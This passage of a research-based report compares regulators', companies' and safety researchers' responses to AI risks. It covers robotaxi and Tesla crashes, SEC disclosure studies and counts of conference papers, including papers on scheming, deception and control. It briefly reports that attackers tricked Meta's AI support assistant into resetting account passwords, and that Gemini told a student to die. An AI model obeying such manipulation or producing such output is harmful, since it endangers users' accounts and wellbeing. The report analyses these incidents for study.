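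The responses to the crash and to the concealment are hard to separate, because Cruise withheld the most important evidence about the hazard. Cruise did not lose its permits over the collision alone. Another driver had caused it, and Cruise's cars stayed on the road for three weeks, until the DMV had learned of the dragging from another agency. The recall was a response to the crash, since it changed the software. California regulators later fined Cruise for the concealment, which was also one of the two grounds for the suspension.

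Punishing concealment severely is reasonable even if the crash itself was a freak event. Regulators rely on companies' own reports to count crashes, so a company that leaves out the worst part of one report makes its whole record less trustworthy.

Cruise's record was also poor before the dragging became public. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, compared crashes per million miles in San Francisco. Cruise's driverless cars had a significantly higher rate than human ride-hail drivers, and Waymo's had a lower one. The comparison covers only about 750,000 Cruise miles, and it was published after the suspension, so it can't have influenced the DMV. But it suggests that Cruise, the company in the headlines, was also more hazardous than Waymo.

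General Motors closed the service in December 2024, citing the cost of expanding it and growing competition. By then Cruise had gone more than a year without its California permits, so the cost GM cited was partly connected to the crash.

### Tesla's driver-assistance crashes

Tesla's Autopilot and its more capable Full Self-Driving (FSD) steer, brake and accelerate, but in cars sold to the public a person must watch the road and be ready to take over. The first known American death in a car running on Autopilot was in Florida in May 2016. NHTSA investigated and closed the case without a recall. It opened a second investigation in August 2021, after Teslas had repeatedly hit parked emergency vehicles. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to add stronger checks on drivers' attention. NHTSA closed the second investigation in 2024, having identified at least 13 fatal crashes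 in which foreseeable misuse of Autopilot apparently played a part.

FSD is now the main subject of investigation. In October 2024 NHTSA began examining about 2.4 million cars after four crashes in poor visibility. A year later it opened a case covering 2.88 million cars after 58 reports of cars running red lights or driving into the wrong lane, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries (Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026)). Sina's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), an overview from September 2026, describes later incidents but does not indicate that the dispute has ended.

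Fatal crashes have also continued. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reports the death of Phillip Eastman, a school board member. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reports three more cases found in federal records. The driving system was engaged in these crashes but did not necessarily cause them, and redactions in the public records make it hard for outsiders to tell.

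Regulators took more than seven years to obtain a major recall after the first Autopilot death, but only three weeks to stop Cruise after a crash that the victim survived. The salience hypothesis explains this difference well, because a driverless car dragging a woman along the street is a strange event, while a Tesla crash looks like an ordinary road accident with a driver to blame.

Legal jurisdiction explains the difference at least as well. Cruise needed a state permit to operate, and the DMV could suspend it at once. Tesla's customers own their cars and remain responsible for driving them, and NHTSA must show that the product is defective before it can force a recall. Tesla also has millions of cars on the road, far more than Cruise had, so many will be in fatal crashes even if the software is harmless. Without knowing how many miles were driven on Autopilot or FSD, and on which roads,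 nobody can say whether 13 is a high number.

NHTSA sometimes acts before a crash. On 3 September 2026, Tesla began offering rides in the Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, and the regulator opened an audit of how Tesla had certified it the same day (NHTSA, *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification*, 2026). The design was conspicuous, but it also raised an obvious question about safety rules written for cars with manual controls.

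### Waymo's crash rates

The best evidence on hazard concerns Waymo. Waymo's own published comparison covers 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. *Rise of the machines* (2026), the independent IIHS study by Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, covers about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. They classified each crash by reading its description, and Collision Repair Mag gives the raw counts.

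| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction (95% confidence interval) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 183 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79% to 85%) | Waymo |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85% to 99%) | Waymo |
| Serious enough to report to police | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60% to 76%) | IIHS |

The counts in the first two rows are calculated from Waymo's percentages and the number of crashes it says it avoided. The intervals assume that crashes are independent and that the human rate is known exactly, so they reflect chance but not errors in the comparison.

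The row on serious injuries rests on very few crashes. Waymo reports 55 fewer than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 94.8%, which implies about 58 for human drivers and 3 for Waymo. A count of 3 is consistent with a long-run average of anywhere between 0.6 and 8.8 crashes over the same distance. Even 8.8 is 85% below 58, so chance variation in Waymo's count makes the size of its advantage uncertain but is too small to reverse it.

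There have been too few fatal crashes to show whether Waymo's cars have a lower death rate than human drivers. By January 2026 the cars had been in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles. Matthew Raifman, a researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that this is a higher death rate than that of American drivers, who cover about 80 million miles per death. At the American rate, 127 million miles would produce about 127 ÷ 80 = 1.6 deaths. But two events are compatible with a long-run average between 0.24 and 7.2, so Waymo's true rate could be anywhere from 85% below the American rate to four and a half times that rate.

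Raifman's comparison also counts deaths differently for Waymo than for the country as a whole. In the first of the crashes, a speeding car hit a line of vehicles at a San Francisco traffic light, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car, as Bigad Shaban of NBC Bay Area reported. National statistics count that death once. Raifman counts it against Waymo's mileage, and doing the same for all seven vehicles in the crash would count it seven times. Waymo agrees that it has driven too little to draw conclusions about deaths, and Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon, thinks a clear answer will take about two billion miles.

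Zipper's other experts object to the comparison as a whole. Henry Liu of the University of Michigan notes that Waymo has mostly driven on slow city streets. That difference would matter if the human figures included freeways, but both studies exclude them, and Waymo also weights human crashes toward the areas where its cars drive most. Waymo cannot yet adjust for time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

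Koopman points out that Waymo's cars in California drive about half of their miles empty, so there are fewer people inside to injure. Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, and that airbags inflate whether or not the car is occupied. Crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle were 82% less common for Waymo's cars than for human drivers, so empty cars can't explain most of the difference.

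Waymo's cars are also newer than most. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims that compared these cars with recent models that have modern driver assistance. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims.

Two objections are harder to answer. First, Missy Cummings of George Mason University says that remote workers who advise the cars may deserve part of the credit, and Waymo does not disclose how much they do. Second, the human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a fleet can beat it and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. Waymo says the mileage data for a fair comparison with such a driver do not exist.

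IIHS is the best check on Waymo's figures because it had no stake in the company. It found 81% fewer injury crashes, almost the same as Waymo's result. Its results vary by city, from 76% fewer police-reportable crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and 4% more in Austin. The Austin result covers only 555,000 miles. Human drivers would have had about two crashes over that distance at the average rate for the four cities, so one fewer Waymo crash would have made Waymo look much safer there than human drivers.

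### Reactions to single Waymo incidents

In October 2025 a Waymo killed Kitkat, a popular neighbourhood cat in San Francisco. KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* describes an outcry over the death and calls for stricter regulation. The next month a Waymo in Arizona stopped on a teenage passenger's foot and stayed there until emergency workers lifted the car. The cat had a name and a local following, so the reaction to its death fits the identifiable-victim effect. However, calls for regulation should not count as evidence of how regulators set priorities.

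Federal regulators responded to a single collision in which a Waymo struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 (NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026)). NHTSA opened an investigation and said the child had run into the street from behind a double-parked car and had minor injuries. Waymo's figures through June 2026 include 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with 93 expected from human drivers. Waymo's record is good by that measure, but a rate for all pedestrians can't show whether its cars drive safely enough around schools.

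The school-bus case also began with publicity. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October 2025 after media reports that a Waymo in Atlanta had passed a bus unloading children. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists "Media Reports" as the prompt. The regulator thought similar incidents were highly likely, according to CBT News' *Waymo faces NHTSA probe after passing stopped school bus*, and it was right. Austin's school district listed 19 incidents in a letter asking Waymo to stop driving when children were travelling to and from school, and Tanya Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, later wrote to the company about that letter.

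Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars are designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release from August 2025 changed how they predict what other road users will do, and some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they were in its way and drove on. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October, so the company might have fixed the problem without any news coverage. It updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall in December. Police had issued 12 citations, and nobody had been hurt.

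Waymo cars kept passing stopped school buses after the update. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers*, 2026). Human drivers break this law too, and five other vehicles passed the same bus at that stop. But in November 2026 NHTSA reported that most of the incidents it had found happened after the update, and it opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked.

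The strictest response to Waymo came the same month. The DMV banned its cars from California's freeways from 11 November, after three of them entered a closed construction area on Highway 101 and another apparently tried to get round a police traffic break (KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). A video of the second incident was popular. Waymo stressed that the construction-site incidents had involved no injuries or collisions (Paoletto (2026), *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It still stopped using freeways in every market, and later in November it recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles because of problems with closed freeway lanes and failures to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

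### One fault in every car

Jonathan Adkins, who heads GHSA, an association of state highway safety officials, complains in its *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often* that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but accept the deaths human drivers cause. If driverless cars are safer than human drivers and regulators keep them off the road because of a few memorable incidents, more people may be hurt.

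The reply is that a single incident means something different for software. When one person drives past a school bus, other drivers are no more likely to do it. When a Waymo does, every car with the same software may do the same in the same situation. The recall report on the school-bus fault covers 3,067 vehicles and estimates the share with the defect at 100%. This is an especially strong case of Slovic's point that an accident can carry information, and it can be put as a product:

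expected repeats = cars with the fault × times each car meets the situation × chance of failure each time

Suppose each of the 3,067 cars met one stopped school bus per school day and illegally passed one in a thousand (both rates are invented). The fleet would make about three illegal passes each school day, but someone watching a single car would probably see nothing wrong for years.

A fault shared by every car in a fleet can still cause crashes only rarely. In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that a crash like the one in San Francisco, with a serious injury, would happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a small fleet might go years without one, but a fleet that drove as far as Waymo's has now driven would have between 3 and 27. The fault was therefore worth fixing before Cruise's fleet grew, even if another such crash was unlikely in the following month.

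Crash rates include crashes from every cause, so they also put an upper limit on the harm that shared faults can have done so far. Waymo's 82% reduction in injuries covers the weeks when its cars had the school-bus fault. But past rates are a weaker guide to the next software release. The August 2025 release, for example, caused behaviour that had not appeared before. Koopman suggests that companies should "reset the odometer" after each major update. However, restarting the count each time would leave too few miles to judge serious injuries, so regulators need other evidence, such as simulations of the situation that went wrong.

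The freeway ban is easier to defend than the reaction to Kitkat's death. Three cars made the same mistake at the same closure, which suggests a repeatable fault. Waymo cars had also driven into construction zones in May, and neither the earlier restrictions nor the corrections had fixed the problem. Neither safety study covers freeways, so Waymo's good record on city streets is little guide to the danger to road workers on freeways. The DMV also restricted only the roads where the fault had appeared, which kept the benefits of the service elsewhere. Kitkat's death might have revealed a shared fault too, if the cars often fail to notice small animals. Another Waymo hit a small dog a week later. Two cases justify testing how the cars detect animals, but they are weak grounds for restricting a whole fleet.

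## Which AI risks companies disclose to investors

Waymo has to report its crashes to federal regulators, but most companies have no duty to tell the public when their AI harms someone. US securities law is a partial exception because it requires companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to describe their main risks, including those from AI, in public documents. Researchers have begun to compare these documents with the incident databases to see which harms companies mention and what makes them change the text.

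### What "material" means

The SEC's Item 105 rule requires a company to discuss the "material factors" that make an investment in it speculative or risky. The SEC amended the rule in 2020, hoping to get fewer generic warnings, according to National Law Review. Companies publish these risk factors in an annual report (usually Form 10-K), update them in quarterly reports, and use Form 8-K to announce important events between reports.

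A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the company's securities. In the Supreme Court's version, which appears in Securities Law Blog's *SEC Publishes More New C&DI On Cybersecurity Rules*, the information must be substantially likely to alter the "total mix" available to investors. For an event that may never happen, both its probability and its size count:

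importance to investors = probability of the event × cost to the company

This resembles an ordinary estimate of risk, except that it counts only the company's losses. A $10 million settlement could be a serious loss for a company that earns $20 million a year and a negligible one for a company that earns $20 billion, even though the victim's injury is the same.

This standard is called financial materiality. Its defenders argue that harms to other people eventually cost the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost revenue. A rival standard, impact materiality, would also require a company to disclose harms that never cost it anything. European sustainability reporting combines the two as "double materiality". In the United States, a company can lawfully omit a harm to the public that it knows about, so a filing is better evidence of what its lawyers think could cost it money than of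 what its managers worry about.

### Matching incidents to filings

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, tested whether companies disclose harms to other people in their filings. They merged records from three databases into 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and September 2026, identified the companies that had provided or deployed the AI, and collected 18,229 filings from 328 of those companies. An AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, assigned each incident one of 24 risk types from the MIT AI Risk Repository. It then looked for the same risk types in the passages about AI in each company's risk factors.

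For 1,901 incidents, the researchers could check whether the company had disclosed that type of risk beforehand. They also checked whether it disclosed the risk in its next regular filing or reported the incident itself on a form for current events.

A human coder labelled 100 incidents and 100 filing passages, and the labels closely matched the AI model's. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.92 for the incidents and 0.89 for the passages. Errors in the AI model's labels are therefore unlikely to explain the large differences the study found.

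The gaps in the sample matter more. The databases over-represent incidents that made the news, and 6,771 of the 9,001 incidents involved no company that files with the SEC. OpenAI is missing because it doesn't file, although it was linked to more incidents than any company that does, except Alphabet, Google's parent. Malicious use accounts for 43% of all incidents but only 8% of the matched ones, largely because the records often name no company. The results describe large listed companies, and five of them (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) account for 76% of the matched incidents.

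### Which harms reached the filings

In 950 of the 1,901 cases, the company disclosed the risk type neither before nor after the incident. In 845 it disclosed the risk type both before and after, in 99 only after, and in 7 only before.

Alphabet had disclosed the risk behind one of two incidents in November 2024 but not the other. In the first, Google's chatbot Gemini told a student to die after the student asked for help with homework. Alphabet had warned in its January 2024 annual report that its AI might produce "harmful content", so the researchers counted this risk as disclosed. In the second, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60% to 80%, which threatened their revenue and press freedom. Alphabet disclosed no risk of that type before or after.

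Alphabet wrote its warning more than nine months before the chatbot's message, so the message, though more vivid, can't have prompted it. In its next annual report, Alphabet added "violation of rights of publicity" to its list of AI risks but did not change what it said about harmful content.

Across all years, companies disclosed the risk type of 67% of system failures, a category that includes malfunctions, false information from chatbots and attacks on AI systems. They did so for only 2% of harms to society at large, which the study defines as damage to the information ecosystem, disinformation and surveillance, and the concentration of power. Most other kinds of harm fell in between, and the differences changed over time:

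| Kind of harm | Risk type disclosed, earlier incidents | Risk type disclosed, incidents from 2024 on |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | 39% (2016–2019) | 81% |
| Discrimination, toxic content, privacy, unsafe use and employment | 24% (before 2024) | 70% |
| Harms to society at large | 1% (before 2024) | 4% |

The high figures overstate how specifically companies described their risks. Alphabet lists harmful content, inaccuracies, discrimination, privacy and several other problems in a single sentence, so any later incident of those types counts as disclosed. When Allmendinger and colleagues reread a sample of matches, only 5 of Alphabet's 27 incidents matched a passage about the same kind of AI system or use. Specific passages were much more common at Tesla, because the company writes about crashes with Autopilot engaged.

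The 2% figure depends on how finely one divides the risks. With seven broad categories instead of 24 types, the disclosed share of harms to society rises from 2% to 42%. Alphabet had written that some uses of AI "may have broad effects on society", which the study did not count as a warning about news outlets. That was fair, because an investor could not have learned anything about search traffic from the phrase. Companies disclosed harms to society less often than system failures at every level of detail.

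### Liability and cost

Tesla began to disclose the risks of unsafe use and unreliable performance in February 2016, three months before the first known American death in a car running on Autopilot. It did not need a famous crash to foresee that it might have to pay for crashes. Tesla had already disclosed the relevant type of risk before 93% of its incidents.

Liability could also explain why companies disclose privacy and discrimination risks. Someone whose data a company misuses can complain to a regulator, demand compensation or leave, but a single reader can't easily sue a search engine for weakening the Turkish press. Companies disclosed the type of risk involved in fewer than half of the privacy and discrimination incidents, which is still a far larger share than for harms to society.

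Fraud is a useful check because its victims are identifiable and often lose a lot of money. Yet in 42% of fraud cases, companies never disclosed the type of risk involved. Many of these cases involved criminals who used a platform, for example to run deepfake scam ads on Facebook. US law largely shields platforms from liability for what other people post, so the company seldom had to cover the victim's loss.

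Whether a company discloses an AI risk seems to depend more on the expected cost relative to the company's size than on whether anyone can sue. In December 2018, a machine in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear spray, sending 24 workers to hospital, one in critical condition. The accident was vivid and the injured workers were easy to identify, but Amazon's annual reports before and after named no harm from AI. Amazon had disclosed the relevant risk type in advance for only 8 of 150 incidents, and Apple for 12 of 72. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that one incident is too small to matter to investors in companies of that size.

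One weakness of this explanation is that the law almost guarantees the result. A company that follows the rules will disclose what could cost it money, even if its managers talk only about the latest scandal. The researchers also observed disclosures but not costs, so they cannot rule out that some harms to society cost companies money that the filings left out.

If companies disclose the AI risks that could cost them money, governments can change what they disclose by making harms more expensive for them. The EU's AI Act allows fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover for prohibited practices. Allmendinger and colleagues recommend this kind of pressure for harms that fall on the public. But if regulators chose their cases from the headlines, the fines would reflect how much attention a harm received rather than how dangerous it was.

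### Single incidents and the release of ChatGPT

Companies' filings rarely changed after AI incidents, which is evidence against the idea that vivid incidents drive what companies disclose. For 845 incidents, the company had disclosed that type of risk both before and after. The relevant passage did not change in 378 of these cases, and in another 368 it changed without adding anything about the risk. Across all 1,901 incidents, 23 (about 1%) led to a revision that referred to the technology, product or harm involved. Companies reported the incident itself in 33 cases.

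The 1% may be slightly too low, because it is hard to separate specific revisions from unspecific ones. In April 2026, hackers tricked Meta's AI support assistant into resetting passwords and took over Instagram accounts. Less than two weeks later, Meta added AI agents to its list of parties that outsiders might trick into disclosing information. This revision comes close to describing the attack, although Meta did not mention that anyone had tricked its assistant, and the study classes it as unspecific.

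Disclosure rose quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In the study, the share of companies disclosing any harm from AI rose from 13% at the end of 2022 to 57% in the third quarter of 2026. Only one company had disclosed the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons by the end of 2022, but 45% had by the third quarter of 2026. The Conference Board, a business research organisation, found an even steeper rise in AI risk disclosure among the large companies in the S&P 500 index, from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025. Its *AI and the New Cyber Risk Landscape* (2026) describes a similar shift among large European companies after 2023, so an American rule is unlikely to have caused the rise.

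ChatGPT drew attention to AI, but it also changed companies' exposure to AI risks. Many companies began to build chatbots into their products or let employees use them, and criminals gained new tools. The timing test cannot separate the effect of attention from the effect of exposure. The harms that companies left out are more informative. Misinformation was a common subject in the news coverage that Allaham and colleagues analysed, yet no more than 2% of companies ever disclosed damage to the information ecosystem, or disinformation and surveillance. If news coverage alone drove disclosure, more filings would have included these risks.

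Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 occasions on which a company began to disclose a risk type, and only 6% followed an incident of that type at the same company within the previous 12 months. For comparison, about 300 companies and 24 risk types make 7,200 combinations, and from 2023 on there were roughly 300 matched incidents a year, so at most about 4% of combinations had an incident in a given year. Companies may therefore be somewhat more likely to disclose a risk after their own incident, although companies with many incidents also use AI more, which could explain the difference.

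An incident may also coincide with legal trouble. In August 2023, Snapchat's chatbot My AI posted an unintelligible image to users unprompted. Snap, which owns Snapchat, had named no harm from AI in its last annual report, but in October it warned that its AI products might not perform as intended. In the same passage, it reported that Britain's privacy regulator had issued a preliminary enforcement notice about My AI that month. The notice could explain the new warning at least as well as the image does.

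### When managers do react to vivid events

The salience of a risk can influence managers' decisions. Dessaint and Matray (2017), in *Do managers overreact to salient risks?*, studied US companies located near a hurricane's path but outside the disaster zone. Compared with companies farther away, these companies increased their cash holdings by 1.1% of total assets, or $15 million on average. They also became more likely to mention hurricane risk in their filings. But one hurricane does not make another more likely, and both effects faded within about two years.

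The companies reacted the first and second time a hurricane came close but not after that, which fits the idea that events become less salient as they become familiar. Companies exposed to earthquakes increased their cash holdings after violent earthquakes outside the United States, though those earthquakes were very unlikely to have affected local business.

AI incidents may have had less effect partly because a hurricane threatens the manager's own company, while many AI incidents mainly hurt other people. The studies also measured different things. Dessaint and Matray had a comparison group and could see how companies used their money. Nobody has yet checked in the same way whether companies near a notorious AI failure spend more on testing.

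The hurricane effect faded. If ChatGPT had likewise caused only a passing alarm, AI warnings should have become rarer again, but they kept spreading for more than three years. This suggests a lasting change in exposure or legal risk, but only weakly, because companies seldom delete AI warnings. Of the 852 cases in which a company had disclosed the risk type before the incident, it had stopped doing so by the next filing in only 7.

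### Incidents that cost investors money

In *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, Chincholikar and Chawla (2026) asked whether investors could learn about particular incidents from company filings. They matched 307 incidents to 21 US-listed companies and searched each company's filings for the 12 months after each incident. The filings described only four incidents specifically enough to identify them and reported a related legal consequence for three more. For most of the others, the filings contained only generic language, which matched both the technology and the harm in just 84 cases.

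The seven exceptions involved large costs or legal proceedings. The property company Zillow reported charges of about $304 million when it closed a business that used an algorithm to buy and resell homes, although the failure injured nobody. General Motors reported a $478 million restructuring adjustment at Cruise, whose robotaxis had lost their California permits. None of the 70 incidents involving misinformation or other content, or the 57 involving errors by generative AI, led to such a disclosure.

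This study is too small to show whether companies disclose severe incidents more often. They disclosed 2 of 42 severe incidents, 1 of 50 moderate ones and 4 of 215 limited ones. The researchers could have reliably detected a difference only if the rate for severe incidents had been at least about seven times the rate for limited ones.

Falling share prices could also make an incident costly, even without a lawsuit. *How artificial intelligence incidents affect banks and financial services firms?* (2024) reports an average short-term loss of 21%, after adjusting for market movements. But it covers only five firms, and other bad news at one or two of them may explain much of a loss that large. *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?* (2026) used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles to track different AI risks and found that investors treat a company's exposure differently depending on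 the kind of risk. Because the measure comes from news stories, it cannot show whether investors were responding to the hazard or to the coverage.

Allmendinger and colleagues cite research by Jiang and co-authors that found share prices reacted less to an incident when the company had already disclosed the risk. Companies therefore have a reason to warn investors early and broadly, even if the warnings don't make their AI any safer.

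### What filings leave out about internal decisions

Lawyers word risk disclosures partly to protect companies from legal action. National Law Review's *What Corporate America Fears About AI* (2025) calls the drafting of risk factors "inherently defensive". A company can face charges for describing a risk as hypothetical after it has happened, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $100 million over such a charge. If a company leaves a subject out altogether, investors cannot sue over a pure omission under the main anti-fraud rule, although the SEC can still act. Companies can reduce both dangers by warning about many things in general terms. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) examined over 30,000 annual reports and found that many AI warnings were generic or gave few details of how the company was reducing the risk.

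Large companies mention damage to their reputation more often than any other AI risk, according to Vien (2025), in *A whopping 72% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI*. This makes it harder to tell whether cost or salience explains their decisions. A chatbot's insult may cost a company nothing in court and still drive away customers if enough people hear about it. Managers who respond to cost will then pay attention to publicity too.

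Few sources show how companies set priorities in private. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* reports that only 2.7% of directors had disclosed expertise in AI in 2025, up from 1.5% in 2021. Many companies were still deciding who should oversee AI and how staff should report problems to management. A company can disclose AI risks in its annual report long before it settles such questions. Congressional investigators had to read internal evaluation records to study why companies chose Chinese models, and similar records would be the best evidence of how companies prioritize AI risks.

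Companies' changes to their products are easier to observe. Meta shut down Facebook's face recognition system in November 2021, eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement in Illinois. Snap added safeguards to My AI in April 2023, six months before it warned investors about the chatbot, so its filings were a late indicator of its attention to the risk.

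## Which AI risks safety researchers study

If anyone's attention follows hazard, safety researchers' should, because they spend more of their time on AI risks than managers or officials do and don't have to decide which risks could cost shareholders money. Three recent studies have counted the risks that researchers write about, and one also compared the counts with recorded incidents.

### Model cards, research and recorded incidents

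Developers who share a model on the website Hugging Face can describe its risks in a model card, a page of documentation. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) compared the risks in these cards with the MIT AI Risk Repository, which lists 967 risks from 43 academic and industry frameworks, and with the 869 incidents then in the AI Incident Database. They used GPT-4o to sort the model-card risks and the incidents into the repository's seven categories.

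| Kind of risk | Model cards | Research frameworks | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | About 40% with the next row | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | See above | 24% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
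| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 7% | 2% |

Rao and colleagues conclude that developers and researchers both overlook malicious use and misinformation. The gap looks largest for developers, but model cards are poor evidence of what developers think. Of the 64,116 cards with a risk section, about 85% had no real information in it, usually because the developer had left the template blank. About 96% of the risk sections were exact copies of others. The table counts these copies, so its first column may mostly show what the makers of a few popular models wrote.

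The gap on malicious use is only five percentage points for researchers. The repository also doesn't measure how much work goes into each risk, because a framework lists fraud once however many people study it. Its percentages depend partly on how finely frameworks divide each subject.

The incident column relies on news coverage because the database does, and the comparison gives every incident the same weight. An image search that showed a Barbie doll as the first female "CEO" counts as much as a deepfake scam that took thousands of dollars from immigrants in Canada. The column therefore shows which kinds of harm reporters noticed but doesn't measure how much harm each kind did.

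### Why past incidents are a poor guide to future harm

Even a perfect record of past harm would not show which risks deserve the most research. Rao and colleagues accept this and call researchers' interest in social and environmental harms "forward-looking". Such harms develop slowly and are hard to trace to a cause, so they rarely make the news.

The objection is stronger for catastrophes. Suppose some kind of AI disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year and would kill a million people (both figures are invented). The expected toll is 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 deaths a year. But the chance of ten years passing without such a disaster is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so an incident database would most likely contain no trace of this enormous risk. Even if the yearly chance were 25%, there would be about a 6% chance of ten years without a disaster. New models can also do things that older ones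 could not, which makes the past an even worse guide.

Research can also prevent incidents. If engineers fixed a fault because of published work, the record would show many papers and few incidents, and the papers would look like wasted effort.

This objection can't excuse every gap. Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation already make up 15% of recorded incidents, and any researcher can say that the harms they study lie in the future. Researchers could defend neglecting fraud by pointing to their work on catastrophes, but only if they are doing that work.

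### How few conference papers are about catastrophes

*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) suggests that few of them are, at least in the papers they publish at major conferences. Silva and Oduro collected 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. They used language models to screen each title and abstract, and identified 2,182 papers on AI safety, which the study defines as work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. Each paper was assigned one main topic.

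| Main topic | Safety papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training (training a model to behave as intended) | 398 | 18.2% |
| Scalable oversight (supervising systems that people can't easily check) | 113 | 5.2% |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% |
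| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 11 | 0.5% |
| Control (limiting the damage an untrustworthy model can do) | 2 | 0.1% |
| Biological risk | 1 | Under 0.1% |

The three largest topics account for 72% of the papers. The last four rows, which Silva and Oduro count as research on catastrophic risk, total 28 papers, or 1.3%. This is evidence against the salience hypothesis, because engineered plagues and machines that deceive their makers are the most vivid dangers in the public debate about AI. If vividness determined what researchers study, there would be far more than 28 papers on them.

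The 1.3% is probably too low. Silva and Oduro counted papers by topic rather than purpose, and a researcher may study interpretability in order to catch a deceptive model. Adding scalable oversight and the theory of how goal-directed agents behave (37 papers) would raise the share to about 8%. Silva and Oduro also left out workshops, preprints, industry reports and the conferences' special tracks for datasets and benchmarks, all places where tests for dangerous capabilities often appear. For example, the American and British governments published their hacking tests as reports on their own websites.

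The number of safety papers and their main topics also depend on how safety is defined. *Brainrot* (2026) counted more than 2,000 safety papers at leading AI conferences in 2025, while Silva and Oduro found 1,282 for that year. The main topics in *Brainrot*'s broader count were information hazards, such as models revealing private data, and discrimination and hate speech. Silva and Oduro class most work on discrimination as AI ethics, a separate field with 4,226 papers in their sample.

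Silva and Oduro complain that safety research ignores harm to Black people. None of the 2,182 safety papers names Black communities in its abstract, and only 11% mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. They acknowledge that the definitions produce part of this result. But they also found studies, presented as ethics research, showing that filters for toxic language, a safety measure, harm speakers of African American English. Safety researchers who don't read these studies may miss a hazard that their own methods create.

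A risk can also seem more neglected than it is, because a topic missing from AI safety papers may be a main subject of AI ethics papers, or the reverse. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) found that only safety papers used terms for catastrophic risks and backdoor attacks, while algorithmic management of workers and unequal environmental effects appeared mostly in ethics papers.

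### Benchmarks, access and incentives

Ease of measurement explains researchers' choice of topics better than salience does. In Silva and Oduro's sample, 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, about 1% studied people, and 0.8% used evidence from deployed systems. A graduate student can download an open-weight model, run a public list of harmful requests on it and count the refusals within days. The same student would need a company's records or victims' cooperation to find out how often scammers succeed with a chatbot's help.

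In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked for work on what happens after companies release their AI systems. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, of which 1,178 dealt with safety and reliability. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. They searched titles and abstracts for words connected with eight areas they considered high-risk, and split the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

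| Area | University papers | Company papers | Share about safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 26% |
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 38% |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 18% |
| Accuracy, including made-up answers | 28 | 24 | 55% |
| Persuasion, flattery and addiction | 16 | 6 | 38% |
| Advertising and hiring | 16 | 5 | 28% |
| Audits and disclosure | 15 | 7 | 85% |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 94% |

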